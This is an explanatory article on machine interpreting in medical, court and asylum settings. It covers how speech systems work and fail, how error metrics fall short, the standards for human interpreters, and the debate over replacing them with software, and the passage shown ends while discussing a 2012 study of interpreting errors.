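# Machine interpretation in medical consultations, courts and asylum interviews

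## What machine interpreting is and how it works

Machine interpreting is the live conversion of speech in one language into speech or text in another by software, with no human interpreter. Most people meet it on a phone while traveling, or in a video meeting. The same software can also carry a conversation in which a mistake costs someone health, liberty or protection, and hospitals, courts and asylum authorities all deal with many people who do not share their language. In the United States alone, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, put the number of people with limited English proficiency at about 25 million, or 8 percent of the population aged five and over. (The term comes from US law. It covers people whose main language is not English and who have limited ability to speak, read, write or understand it.)

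The two main speakers in a medical consultation are the patient, who describes what is wrong, and the clinician, who asks questions. The clinician settles on a diagnosis and proposes a treatment, which the patient accepts or refuses. Examinations and tests also inform these decisions, but the patient's account often determines which tests the clinician orders.

More people speak in a courtroom. Lawyers question witnesses and defendants, and a judge or jury decides the case on the testimony and other evidence. A defendant also has to follow hours of talk between other people. If the official record is kept only in the court's language, the interpreted version of a witness's answer becomes the evidence, and the original words are lost unless someone recorded them.

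In an asylum interview, an applicant explains to an official why going home would be dangerous. The official asks follow-up questions and writes a record, and that official or a colleague then decides whether to grant protection. Applicants often have few documents, so the decision can depend on whether the account is detailed and consistent. In all three settings, the person making the decision usually has only the interpreted version to rely on.

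### Speech, text and delay

Interpreting deals with speech and translation with writing. A translator can reread the text and look words up, but an interpreter hears each sentence once, with its hesitations and false starts, while two people wait. Many machine interpreting systems use machine translation, the conversion of written text by software, as their middle step, which is probably why people so often confuse the two. A good result on hospital leaflets is weak evidence of how the same software will perform on a feverish patient talking through a mask.

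Human interpreters work in two modes. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits for the speaker to stop, then repeats what they said in the other language. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks a few seconds behind the speaker, who keeps talking. Medical consultations and asylum interviews mostly use the consecutive mode. Courts use both, typically consecutive for a witness's answers and simultaneous for a defendant who needs to follow the rest of the proceedings.

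Machine interpreters also work either turn by turn or continuously. LingualAI, an app that the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston built for clinics, works turn by turn. In its logs, an average of 9.7 seconds passed between a spoken message and the finished rendering. Singh and colleagues regard that as within a normal conversational pause, which seems generous because over 60 turns it adds almost ten minutes to a consultation. Other systems produce speech continuously while the speaker is still talking.

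When a system interprets continuously, waiting for more speech can make the meaning clearer, but it also increases the listener's lag, as Yan, Li and colleagues note in *EviSI* (2026). How long the system has to wait depends partly on grammar. Japanese puts the verb, together with any negation, at the end of the sentence, so software that starts speaking English early has to choose its wording before it hears whether the sentence is negative. The translation company DeepL attributes the lag in its own voice product to differences in word order, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages*. A system can replace a wrong subtitle a moment later, though this causes what DeepL calls flickering, but it can't replace words it has already spoken aloud.

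Research systems have become quick, and *SimulU* (2026) reports delays of one to two seconds. *DIAL-S2ST* (2026), which presents a speech-to-speech system that learns to control its delay, measures both the average lag during speech and the time the output takes to finish after the speaker stops. A system with a short average lag can still fall silent in the middle of a phrase, and *NaturalFlow* (2026) notes that most of this research treats pauses as a by-product.

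### Four kinds of error

Suppose a doctor asks a Spanish-speaking patient how the week has gone, and the patient answers: *No tengo dolor, pero me da fatiga si subo las escaleras sin la pastilla.* A qualified interpreter (someone who has tested language skills and training and is bound by a code of ethics) might translate this as "I'm not in pain, but I get short of breath if I climb the stairs without my tablet." *Fatiga* can mean tiredness or, for some speakers, trouble breathing, so an interpreter who was unsure would ask which the patient meant.

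| Kind of error | What happens | What the doctor might get |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the patient said is missing | "I'm not in pain." |
| Addition | Something the patient never said appears | "I'm not in pain, but I get short of breath and dizzy if I climb the stairs without my tablet." |
| Substitution | One word or phrase takes the place of another | "I'm not in pain, but I get tired if I climb the stairs without my tablet." |
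| Distortion | The parts are there, but their relation, certainty or force has changed | "I'm not in pain, but I get short of breath, yes. I climb the stairs without my tablet." |

All four renderings are good English, but any of them could be a clinically significant error, meaning one that changes the medical meaning enough to affect diagnosis, treatment, consent or safety. For example, a doctor may order different tests for a patient who gets breathless on the stairs than for one who gets tired.

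### A cascade, step by step

A cascade system runs speech recognition, text translation and speech synthesis in sequence. LingualAI's developers count five stages because they separate voice capture from recognition and add a step that cleans up the text before translation. Each stage works mainly from the previous stage's output, so an early error usually reaches the listener.

**Capture.** A microphone picks up the patient along with the monitor, the corridor and anyone else in the room. A turn-based system also needs a rule for when the speaker has finished. If the patient stops for breath after *dolor*, the software may close the turn there and deliver "I'm not in pain." The breathlessness then arrives as a stray fragment, or the doctor has already moved on to the next question. Noise alone can do a lot of damage. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*,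 ran 22 systems on 16 collections of recordings and scored the translations automatically on a scale that tops out at 100. A cascade of the recognizer Whisper and the language model Aya got 93.2 on clean sentences read aloud in English and 66.2 on YouTube clips with background noise. With a different recognizer, Seamless, in front of the same language model, the score on the clips was 36.6. (The clips also differ in subject and style, so noise does not account for the whole drop.)

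The speech recognizer converts sound into the words that its training makes most probable. Its typical mistake is to replace a word with one that sounds similar. *PiDA* (2026) found that most word substitutions in Vietnamese were of this kind. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found that one wrong character in Korean can change which question the speaker was asking. In *VākQA* (2026), a Telugu test, a recognizer replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar. A question-answering model correctly answered "fungus" when given an accurate transcript, but answered "heat" when given the faulty one.

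Negations are especially vulnerable to transcription errors because they are short and often unstressed. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" turning into "there isn't some extra bleeding." The Spanish patient's answer has a similar weak point at the start, where only a pause distinguishes *No tengo dolor* ("I'm not in pain") from *No, tengo dolor* ("No, I'm in pain").

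Recognizers also produce text for speech that never took place. The best-studied case is Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and judged roughly 38 percent of those cases potentially harmful or misleading. The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses or weak voices. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports invented text in 121,378 of 301,317 runs (40.3 percent) on audio with no speech. Much of this text is harmless-looking filler, such as subtitle phrases and repeated acknowledgments. But people who are in pain or describing violence pause a lot, and an invented "okay" after a question about consent would be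 hard to tell from a real one. These findings cover particular versions of one recognizer, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a document on the company's newest audio models, still lists hallucination as a possible limitation of the transcription models.

**Clean-up.** Some recognizers output words without punctuation, which translation software relies on heavily to tell where sentences begin and which words belong together. *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026), on Nepali, adds a separate step to restore the punctuation. In the patient's sentence, *si* ("if") sounds almost the same as *sí* ("yes"), so a misplaced full stop is enough to turn the condition into the distortion in the last row of the table, in which the patient admits to skipping the medicine.

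More ambitious clean-up removes false starts and corrects medical terms, but it can introduce errors. *AI_LectureNote* (2026) tested such rewriting on transcripts of Korean-English medical lectures. In one lecture on cancer drugs, the rewritten text confused antimetabolites with alkylating agents, a different class of drug. Deleting hesitations is also questionable when the listener is a judge or an asylum official, who may want to know that the speaker hesitated.

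**Translation.** The translation module maps the cleaned text onto probable wording in the other language. At this stage, *fatiga* becomes "tired" because that is the more common sense in most text, and a trailing condition like *sin la pastilla* can drop out of an otherwise good sentence. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, describes a hypothetical patient whose idiom for tightness in the chest is translated as "discomfort" rather than "pressure," so the clinician puts off further examination. She also warns that cautious advice can become definite and urgent advice can sound optional. These problems arise partly because developers train translation models mostly on clean text, then feed them transcripts full of recognition errors.

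**Synthesis.** Last, the system turns the translated text into speech. A plain transcript does not record the speaker's tone, so the synthesizer has to work out pauses and stress from the text alone. Bilingual clinicians who rated LingualAI mostly criticized its delivery rather than its meaning. For example, it said "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?" with misplaced pauses or odd emphasis. Stressing "still" in that question can make it sound as if the clinician is surprised that the patient has not stopped.

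Losses at successive stages add up. If each of four stages preserved the meaning of 97 sentences in 100, and failures were independent, about 89 in 100 would keep their meaning through all four. Real failures are not independent, since a noisy sentence tends to go wrong at several stages. *VākQA* measured these losses with a question-answering model, which scored 3.63 with accurate Telugu transcripts and 2.74 with machine translations of them. Complete cascades, which also had recognition errors, scored between 2.44 and 2.80. Most of the loss came from translation, although recognition errors alone made 11.9 percent of the answers worse and only 4.8 percent better.

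### Systems without a transcript

A direct system skips the intermediate written stage and maps speech in one language onto text or speech in another within one model. In principle this removes a place for errors to enter, saves time and keeps the speaker's tone available throughout the process. However, a direct system needs recordings paired with their translations, which are scarce, whereas developers can train a cascade's recognizer and translator separately on large existing collections. A newer variant, the SpeechLLM, attaches an audio encoder to a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to use the knowledge of language that the model gained from text.

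So far, removing the written stage has not reliably improved results. Papi and colleagues compared 12 cascades with 4 traditional direct systems and 6 SpeechLLMs, and judged the cascades the most reliable overall. On clean speech into English, the Whisper and Aya cascade scored 92.6, the traditional direct system Seamless 88.3, and the best SpeechLLM, Qwen3-Omni, 93.5. Human judges would confirm a two-point difference about nine times in ten, so the cascade and Qwen3-Omni were practically level and Seamless was clearly behind. Cascades also did best in the 2025 simultaneous track of the main annual conference on spoken language translation, according to *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026). In noise, however, Jung and Choi found that a model with direct audio input answered spoken Korean questions better than a cascade built on a similar language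 model.

Papi and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and scored text output rather than speech, so their ranking does not establish how the large commercial systems of late 2026 compare. It does suggest that a vendor's choice between a cascade and a direct system is a poor guide to accuracy. The choice still matters because a cascade leaves a transcript of the patient's words as the system recognized them, which a bilingual person can check afterward, while a direct system leaves one only if its makers add that feature.

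### What the products of 2026 do

Commercial products have moved toward continuous speech and more languages. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announces a model that detects more than 70 languages, imitates the speaker's intonation and pace, and stays a few seconds behind the speaker. It is rolling out in the free Google Translate app, so any clinician with a phone can use it. People also use such tools for longer exchanges. Kapur (2026) reports in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* that more than a third of live translation sessions last longer than five minutes.

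OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a translation model for developers that provides live transcripts and costs $0.034 a minute, or about two dollars an hour. The model takes input in more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. That limit is reasonable for broadcasts, but in a consultation it could mean that the doctor understands the patient but can't reply in the patient's language. Cabral reports in *Zoom launches live voice translation, with Arabic coming in late 2026* (2026) that the video-meeting company Zoom started its voice translation with English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish, and plans to add Arabic in late 2026.

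DeepL released a direct speech-to-speech model, Aure v2, on November 26, 2026. The company reports half the median delay of its predecessor and, between English and Japanese, 32 percent fewer errors than Google's model. EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) notes that DeepL did not give the delay in seconds, the sample sizes, the test conditions or the definition of an error. A hospital could not tell from these figures whether the 32 percent reduction was in grammar mistakes or in dropped negations.

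Google says its model's language detection can fail on non-native accents, on similar languages and when speakers switch languages quickly. It also says that some background noise gets through, and that the translated voice may change after a long pause or stay the same when several people talk in rapid succession. Voice errors are more serious in a courtroom than in a meeting, because a defendant who hears the prosecutor and the judge in the same voice may lose track of who said what.

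### Why fluent output can be wrong

Older translation software tended to produce garbled grammar when it failed, so readers could tell something was wrong. Modern systems build their output from what is probable in the target language, even when the input is unclear, so grammar and tone reveal little about accuracy. Lopez Vera calls this the "confidence illusion", because the machine delivers a guess in the same tone as an accurate translation, whereas a human interpreter can stop and ask what the patient meant.

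Researchers call the worst of these failures hallucinations, but their definitions vary. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) counts invented content and serious contradictions of the original, but not confusions of similar sounds, bad grammar or meaningless repetition. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) also counts output in the wrong language, irrelevant text and refusals to translate. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

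The standard automatic scores have a similar blind spot. Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words the person actually said. The patient's sentence has 14 words. If the recognizer loses the opening *No*, the error rate is 1/14, about 7 percent, and a patient without pain is now in pain. If it loses *las* before *escaleras*, the error rate is the same 7 percent and nothing has happened. Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians judge 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech for their effect on clinical understanding, and found that word error rate tracked those judgments poorly. So did scores that try to compare meaning. The clinicians themselves agreed on only 79 percent of the cases at first, mostly because they drew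 the line between harmless and slightly harmful in different places.

Translation scores do no better. Yan and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei's translation center, had professional interpreters mark six commercial simultaneous systems between English and Chinese. COMET, a widely used automatic score, matched the interpreters' judgment of which of two systems was better in about 9 of 15 pairings from English to Chinese; chance alone would give 7 or 8. The interpreters' marks for the best and worst systems were less than ten points apart within any one set of recordings, but the same system averaged 86 on one set of English recordings and 62 on another. The material seems to affect the marks more than the choice of system does, which is a reason to test a product on the kind of conversations it will be used for.

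Scoring speech output often depends on speech recognition as well. *DIAL-S2ST*, for example, runs the synthetic voice through Whisper and scores the transcript. Software also cannot yet reliably flag its own bad sentences. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) found that automatic systems mark faulty passages about half as well as people do, in a small test of two talks totalling 24 minutes.

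### Why some languages fare worse

All these components learn from examples, and some languages have far fewer examples than others. A low-resource language is one with little recorded speech or digital text from which systems can learn. The shortage affects every stage, because the recognizer learns from fewer voices, the translator from fewer paired sentences, and the clean-up step from fewer medical terms. Direct systems, which need paired recordings, tend to be affected most. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has or how well systems handle it. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers, yet the recognizer that confused ringworm with another word made about three mistakes for every ten words.

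A model with little training data in a language can still produce text that looks like that language. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) studied words that language models made up while translating into Irish. An English-speaking doctor using such a model to talk to a patient would not notice a made-up word that a fluent Irish speaker would notice at once.

The same shortage affects dialects, but it is harder to notice because the product lists the language as supported. Papi and colleagues used recordings of the same speakers reading the same passages in Standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect, so little except the variety changed. Across nine cascades, translation quality was 32 to 49 percent lower for the dialects than for Standard Mandarin. For the two strongest SpeechLLMs, it was 18 and 20 percent lower. This is one of the better arguments for direct audio input, though a drop of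 a fifth is still large.

Testing is also concentrated on the languages with the most data. The same comparison covers English paired with German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Dutch, because most of the models support these languages. For the languages of many asylum applicants, there is often no comparable test. A count of supported languages is not a substitute, because a single entry such as "Arabic" may have to serve both a Moroccan and an Iraqi who would struggle to understand each other.

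## The view that only qualified humans should interpret

Interpreters' associations, several court bodies and some health researchers think that only qualified people should interpret in medical consultations, courtrooms and asylum interviews, or at least that no machine should do so unsupervised. Their case includes the errors described above, but an argument based only on error rates would weaken as the software improves. Their more durable argument is that interpreters do much more than translate words, and that a cheaper alternative could affect the supply of interpreters.

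The International Federation of Translators took the strictest position in its *Position Paper on the Use of AI in Interpreting* (2024), which responded to a draft Czech law that would have let officials use a "certified technical device" instead of a court interpreter in immigration proceedings. The federation rejects this even as a stopgap when no interpreter can be found, because an authority that supplies a device has not supplied an interpreter. The American Translators Association's *Think AI Should Replace Interpreters?* (2025) opposed a proposal in Wisconsin to let courts use AI in place of a qualified interpreter. The association's *ATA Advocacy Hard at Work* (2026) reports that a later bill to allow this failed in the state senate in March 2026.

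Most other bodies leave some room for software under supervision. EULITA, the European association of legal interpreters and translators, accepts AI in legal settings only if a qualified professional who knows both languages checks the output. The American Translators Association quotes similar guidance from the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT) that human translators must review every AI-generated translation. Live speech leaves little time for such review. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) tells US courts never to use machine translation for court events. In Australia, NAATI, which certifies interpreters, advises that some contexts are too risky or confidential for machines. *AUSIT Position Statement* (Hlavac, Skewes and colleagues, 2025), written for the country's professional association, concludes that replacing interpreters with AI alone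 carries a considerable risk that people will fail to communicate.

*Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting* (Roat, 2024) sets out the position of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care in the US. The council has "significant concerns" about services that use AI alone, though it concedes that some of the limits may disappear as the technology improves.

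### What the codes require

Medical and court interpreters share core duties. They must interpret what is said without adding, leaving out or changing anything. They must stay impartial and keep what they hear confidential. They must also ask when something is unclear, correct their own mistakes, and say so when they can no longer do the job properly.

A medical interpreter's work starts before the consultation. Roat describes a short pre-session in which the interpreter learns what the appointment is for, warns everyone that everything said will be interpreted, and asks people to pause often and speak to each other directly. During the consultation, the interpreter watches the patient's face as well as listening. An interpreter who stops to ask what the patient meant by *fatiga* also tells the doctor what they are asking, so that everyone can follow the exchange.

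Courts want interpreters to take less initiative. *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), published in June by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), says that interpreters should not advise anyone, explain legal consequences, mediate or take a side. They should also preserve pauses, hesitations and false starts, which may count as evidence, and resist any pressure to tidy them up. If a witness points at a photograph and says "It happened right there," the judge asks the witness to describe the place in words, and the interpreter translates the answer.

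| Situation | Medical interpreter | Court interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is ambiguous | Asks what the speaker meant and tells both sides | Asks for clarification, and the speaker settles it on the record |
| A listener seems not to understand | Watches for this and can raise it | Leaves any explanation to the judge or a lawyer |
| A cultural difference may mislead | Points it out | May ask for clarification but does not mediate |
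| The person is in danger | Speaks up if a patient is at significant immediate risk | Does not advocate for anyone |
| The interpreter made a mistake | Corrects it | Corrects it on the record |

The International Organization for Standardization also has separate standards for legal interpreting (ISO 20228:2019) and health care interpreting (ISO 21998:2020), in addition to a general interpreting standard (ISO 18841:2018). All three are voluntary, and none is an examination that an individual can pass. CEPEJ cites the general and legal standards to support its own benchmark of recognized interpreter training, preferably at a university and with a specialization in legal work.

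### How courts test interpreters

The US federal courts sort interpreters into three groups, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*. Certified interpreters have passed a performance examination, in which candidates must interpret. The pass mark is fixed, so a candidate's result does not depend on how others perform. Where the office has no examination for a language, an interpreter can count as "professionally qualified" by passing a comparable test, such as the United Nations' interpreter test or a state court's oral examination, or by belonging to one of two associations of conference interpreters.

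Everyone else falls into a group called "language skilled or ad hoc." The label is confusing because "ad hoc interpreters" usually means relatives and bilingual staff in this field. People in this group have satisfied a judge, through structured questioning, that they can interpret court proceedings. Even so, the judge may have to ask lawyers to slow down, simplify their language and explain legal terms to the interpreter.

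An examination can measure an interpreter's accuracy and speed, but it can show much less reliably whether they will keep a secret, admit to being tired or own up to a mistake in front of a judge. For those duties, courts depend on background checks, an oath and the option of not hiring the same person again.

### Team interpreting

Human interpreters make more mistakes as they tire. According to Illinois Courts' *Team Interpreting BenchCard*, accuracy drops significantly after 30 minutes, often without the interpreter realizing it. The profession's remedy is to add a second interpreter. In its *Guidelines on How to Manage and Deliver Team Interpreting Services* (2026), NAJIT wants courts to require a team whenever a hearing may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting or 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting.

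One interpreter speaks while the other supports, and they swap roles at agreed intervals, for example every 15 to 20 minutes. The supporting interpreter gets some rest but also listens to both languages for errors, looks up terms, keeps time and watches their colleague for signs of fatigue. If the supporting interpreter hears a significant error, one of the two asks the judge for permission to confer. If they agree that a correction is due, they make it on the record in the name of the team, so neither has to accuse the other in open court.

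An interpreter working alone has weaker protections. NAJIT supplies a model letter for requesting a ten-minute break from the judge after every 30 minutes of interpreting. It also supplies a statement for informing the court that fatigue is preventing the interpreter from meeting their duty of accuracy, and a form, the Interpreter Notice of Reservation, for putting the problem in writing. The judge then has to decide whether to find a second interpreter, allow longer breaks or postpone.

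Sign language interpreters have worked in teams for decades, but NAJIT admits that courts have been uneven in providing teams for spoken languages, and Illinois Courts acknowledge that there are too few certified interpreters to provide a team every time. Working without a team can have bad results. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI* (2026) describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, in which more than 200 interpreting errors, none involving AI, emerged in the evidence of an Arabic-speaking witness. The trial continued only after a second interpreter had reviewed the work and the transcripts had been revised. The case is a reason not to be complacent about human interpreters, but it also supports the main idea behind teams, that catching errors takes another person who knows both languages.

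### The argument

The case for reserving these encounters to people can be put as three premises:

1. An interpreter's duties require judgment, and someone who answers for the result.
2. Software can provide neither.
3. Once institutions accept a cheaper substitute, it becomes the normal service, and the supply of qualified interpreters shrinks.

The first two are reasons not to use machine interpretation today. The third is a reason to refuse it even when it would help the person who needs interpretation now, because of its effect on people who come later.

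### Judgment

Interpreting under the medical code clearly takes judgment. The interpreter has to decide whether an odd phrase matters enough to interrupt a frightened patient, or whether a nod means "yes" or only "go on." The premise is weaker in court, where the judge manages the pace and orders clarifications, and the codes leave interpreters few other decisions. Court interpreters still need judgment, but of a narrower kind, mainly to notice when a statement is ambiguous and say so. A court that forbids interpreters to mediate has little reason to object that a machine doesn't mediate.

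Software could also take over some of the duties on the list. It can play a pre-session script in the patient's language, and designers could have it announce every request for clarification to both sides. It doesn't get tired as a session goes on, and it has no social ties to the applicant. CEPEJ warns that in small language communities, such ties and worries about confidentiality can undermine trust in a human interpreter. But Roat points out that a system reflects the biases of the material it learned from, and that a breach at a vendor could expose thousands of patients, while an indiscreet interpreter may expose one.

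A language model can produce the question "Do you mean tired or short of breath?", but building a system that asks it at the right moment is harder. The system has to ask often enough to avoid passing on guesses, but not so often that the consultation becomes unbearable. This requires it to detect when it is likely to be wrong, which current systems do badly. Roat therefore asks vendors how their product monitors itself, how it detects that a listener is lost, and how it would speak up for a patient in danger. A hospital could ask any vendor the same questions and request a demonstration.

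Fantinuoli's *Interpreting without intelligence* (2025) gives the best reply to the claim that software could never do the job. Some scholars hold that a machine can't "interpret" because interpreting requires agency, a body and a place in the situation. Fantinuoli thinks this confuses the process with the result. Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat grandmasters without thinking like them. If a machine conveys the message as well as a competent interpreter, how it does so matters little. He adds that people tend to judge a technology by its present limits, though today's systems are likely the least capable we will see.

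This seems right but incomplete, because the result has to include everything the codes require. If the doctor never learns which kind of *fatiga* the patient has, the outcome is poor even if the sentence was translated well. Fantinuoli himself expects machines to match competent interpreters in the short term only for particular language pairs and in well-defined settings. He also says the risk of misuse is considerable in courts, asylum hearings and medical consultations.

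The associations' conclusions go further than the evidence they cite. The American Translators Association relies on a World Health Organization trial of Wordly, a commercial AI interpreting product, for use at the organization's meetings. Only one of 90 tests earned a passing grade, and even that one had errors that could have embarrassed the organization. The result is striking because the tests were in the organization's official languages, for which there is plenty of training data. But the trial covered one product, for conference use, in 2025 or earlier. It supports caution about buying such a product without testing it, but no trial can establish what future software will be unable to do.

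### Who answers for a mistake

A federal court interpreter swears an oath to interpret accurately. The judge can ask why they chose a particular word, and the court can stop hiring them. Hlavac and colleagues add that Australian practitioners are liable for their errors, but that it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for an AI tool's errors. They say most government agencies there consider this risk unacceptable. The American Translators Association expects that when a machine's error leads to a wrongful conviction or a death, the company that sold the machine will have disclaimed all liability.

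The International Federation of Translators argues that a device can't be liable and that whoever supplies it should be. This is a strong objection to current contracts, but not to software as such, because a legislature could make suppliers liable and a hospital could refuse to buy from a vendor that won't accept liability. The more awkward problem is that the doctor who opened the app, the manager who chose it and the company that trained it can each blame someone else. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that gains in efficiency can hide errors, make them harder to trace and shift responsibility from one group to another.

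Human interpreters are not fully accountable either. The International Federation of Translators objects that the Czech draft gave a foreigner only until the end of the session to challenge the interpretation, although neither the foreigner nor the official would usually know both languages. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to human interpreters. CEPEJ points out that interpreting by itself leaves no record, and recommends recording both the original speech and the interpretation where the law allows. A reviewer could use the recording to check a human or a machine afterward, but it would not replace a colleague who catches an error while the witness is still on the stand.

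### From stop-gap to normal service

Lopez Vera argues that routinely replacing qualified interpreters would normalize a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak the main language. The International Federation of Translators fears that it would also leave fewer and less skilled interpreters. For example, a hospital could bring in software for nights when it can't find an interpreter, and managers could then start using it on ordinary days because it costs less. Interpreters would lose work, fees would fall and fewer people would train, which would worsen the shortage that led the hospital to buy the software.

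Roat reports that by mid-2024 companies were already offering to replace US health organizations' interpreters entirely. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026) finds that AI tools have started to transform a market that a few large vendors used to dominate. The Wisconsin proposal did not limit AI to cases where no interpreter was available. Fantinuoli, who does not oppose the technology, expects lower demand in parts of the market and pressure on fees.

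None of this measures how many medical or court interpreters have left. Petrocheilou, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Interpreting*, cites research that ranks interpreters and translators first among occupations for how much their tasks overlap with what people use AI for, at 98 percent. That overlap does not necessarily mean job loss, since interpreters can use the same tools to prepare glossaries. Buyers also sometimes change their minds. In *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting*, a conference interpreter writing as rpstranslations (2026) describes an organizer who looked for human interpreters for two more events after AI got names and places wrong at an earlier one and left many attendees unhappy. This is one anecdote, from a setting where the audience could complain. Patients and asylum applicants have much less power to have a supplier replaced.

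Hlavac and colleagues note that AI tools don't yet work well for most of the more than 350 languages used in Australia. If software took the Spanish or Mandarin work first, agencies could lose their steadiest income while courts and hospitals still needed them to find interpreters for rare languages.

Allowing exceptions when no qualified interpreter is available need not lead courts to use them to save money. The U.S. federal courts offer a precedent from before AI. Their Administrative Office received legal advice in 1993, reaffirmed in 2015, that courts should use uncertified interpreters only when they can't find a certified one, and never to save money. For short, simple hearings, the office's policy ranks a certified interpreter on the telephone above an uncertified one in the room. CEPEJ's guidelines take a similar approach to rare languages. They describe a court in Vienna that brings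 in a Somali interpreter from Berlin by video, and another court that uses a bilingual member of the community for Tigré only after finding no one on the official lists. In the Tigré case, the judge checks that the person is independent, keeps the questions short and records the reasons for the exception.

Those examples also show that a qualified human is often unavailable. People who hold this view answer that institutions should pay interpreters better and train more of them, which is sound advice but doesn't help someone whose hearing is tomorrow. They disagree about whether to use a machine in such cases. The International Federation of Translators rejects it even then, which makes sense if exceptions tend to spread. Lopez Vera accepts it as a supervised supplement when no professional is available, but this position makes sense only if institutions can keep the exception rare.

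## The view that a machine is better than no interpreter

A patient in an emergency department at three in the morning may need an interpreter before the hospital can find a qualified one. On this view, it is fair to compare a machine with what the patient would get without it, which may be a long wait, a relative, gestures or nothing. In the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) calls AI translation in health care a good news story and reasons that if it can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places.

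The argument depends on three claims:

1. The right test of a machine is whether it improves on what the person would otherwise get.
2. Many people can't get a qualified interpreter when they need one.
3. A machine does better than a wait, an untrained helper or nothing.

Comparing the options that are actually available seems reasonable, since even an ideal interpreter can't help the doctor or the patient if they aren't there. The claims about interpreters' availability and about which alternatives machines improve on need more evidence.

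### How often patients go without

The best figures on interpreter use come from emergency departments. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries and estimated that staff used a professional interpreter in 29 percent of visits by patients who needed one. The rate was 49 percent for children and 16 percent for adults. It was 0.3 percent in one Canadian department and 1.8 percent in a British one. Rates vary so much that the expected range for a department not yet studied is 0 to 79 percent. The average is probably somewhat too low, because few of the studies recorded whether a patient had declined an interpreter or seen a bilingual doctor.

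Some patients had an interpreter for only part of the visit. In one US department that Li and colleagues describe, staff used a professional interpreter for 8 of 10 assessments by a doctor but only 12 of 66 later reassessments.

Doctors' offices do only somewhat better. Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care*, surveyed 230 US doctors who had patients with limited English proficiency. Half regularly used professional interpreters, and 53 percent regularly used ad hoc ones, such as relatives, with some doing both. Only about a third of the eligible doctors responded, and people tend to overstate good habits in surveys.

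St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). Most assignments took less than an hour, and the vast majority required the interpreter to travel to the hospital. In July 2026 the hospital was asking technology companies for quotations. It wanted a tool staff could use immediately when they urgently needed to make themselves understood, and for quick questions about medical history in short appointments.

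Interpreting is weakest in urgent care, perhaps because a hospital can book an interpreter ahead for a clinic appointment but not for someone who has just arrived by ambulance. Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, made 10,793 interpreter bookings in 64 languages over 17 months. More than 90 percent were for outpatients, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times*.

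### Waiting in court and in the asylum system

Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters (Austin, 2026, *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*). Courts in Queens, New York, have 41 interpreters for a population that speaks more than 160 languages (Powelson, *160 languages, 41 interpreters*). These counts don't show how many hearings went ahead without an interpreter, or how long people waited.

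A judge in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, told TMJ4's *Slowing down justice* that two of the four trials she had held in four weeks needed interpreters for both sides and were at risk of not going ahead. The broadcaster WPR reported in 2025 that courts in the state were postponing hearings while officials searched for the right interpreter, and that some defendants spent longer in jail before trial as a result.

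Comparable figures for asylum interviews are scarce. The Czech proposal to let officials use a device in immigration proceedings suggests that authorities sometimes can't find an interpreter, but it doesn't show how often. Applicants can also lose their interview because of policy, which neither a human nor a machine interpreter would change. In the United States, an interim rule of July 28, 2026 removed the requirement to interview some applicants. According to the NYC Public Advocate (2026), who opposes the rule, the immigration agency estimates that 132,167 people a year will go without an interview if it becomes permanent.

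### How well untrained people interpret

In the most cited comparison, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters took part in 20 visits and ad hoc interpreters in 27, and 10 visits had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged which could have clinical consequences.

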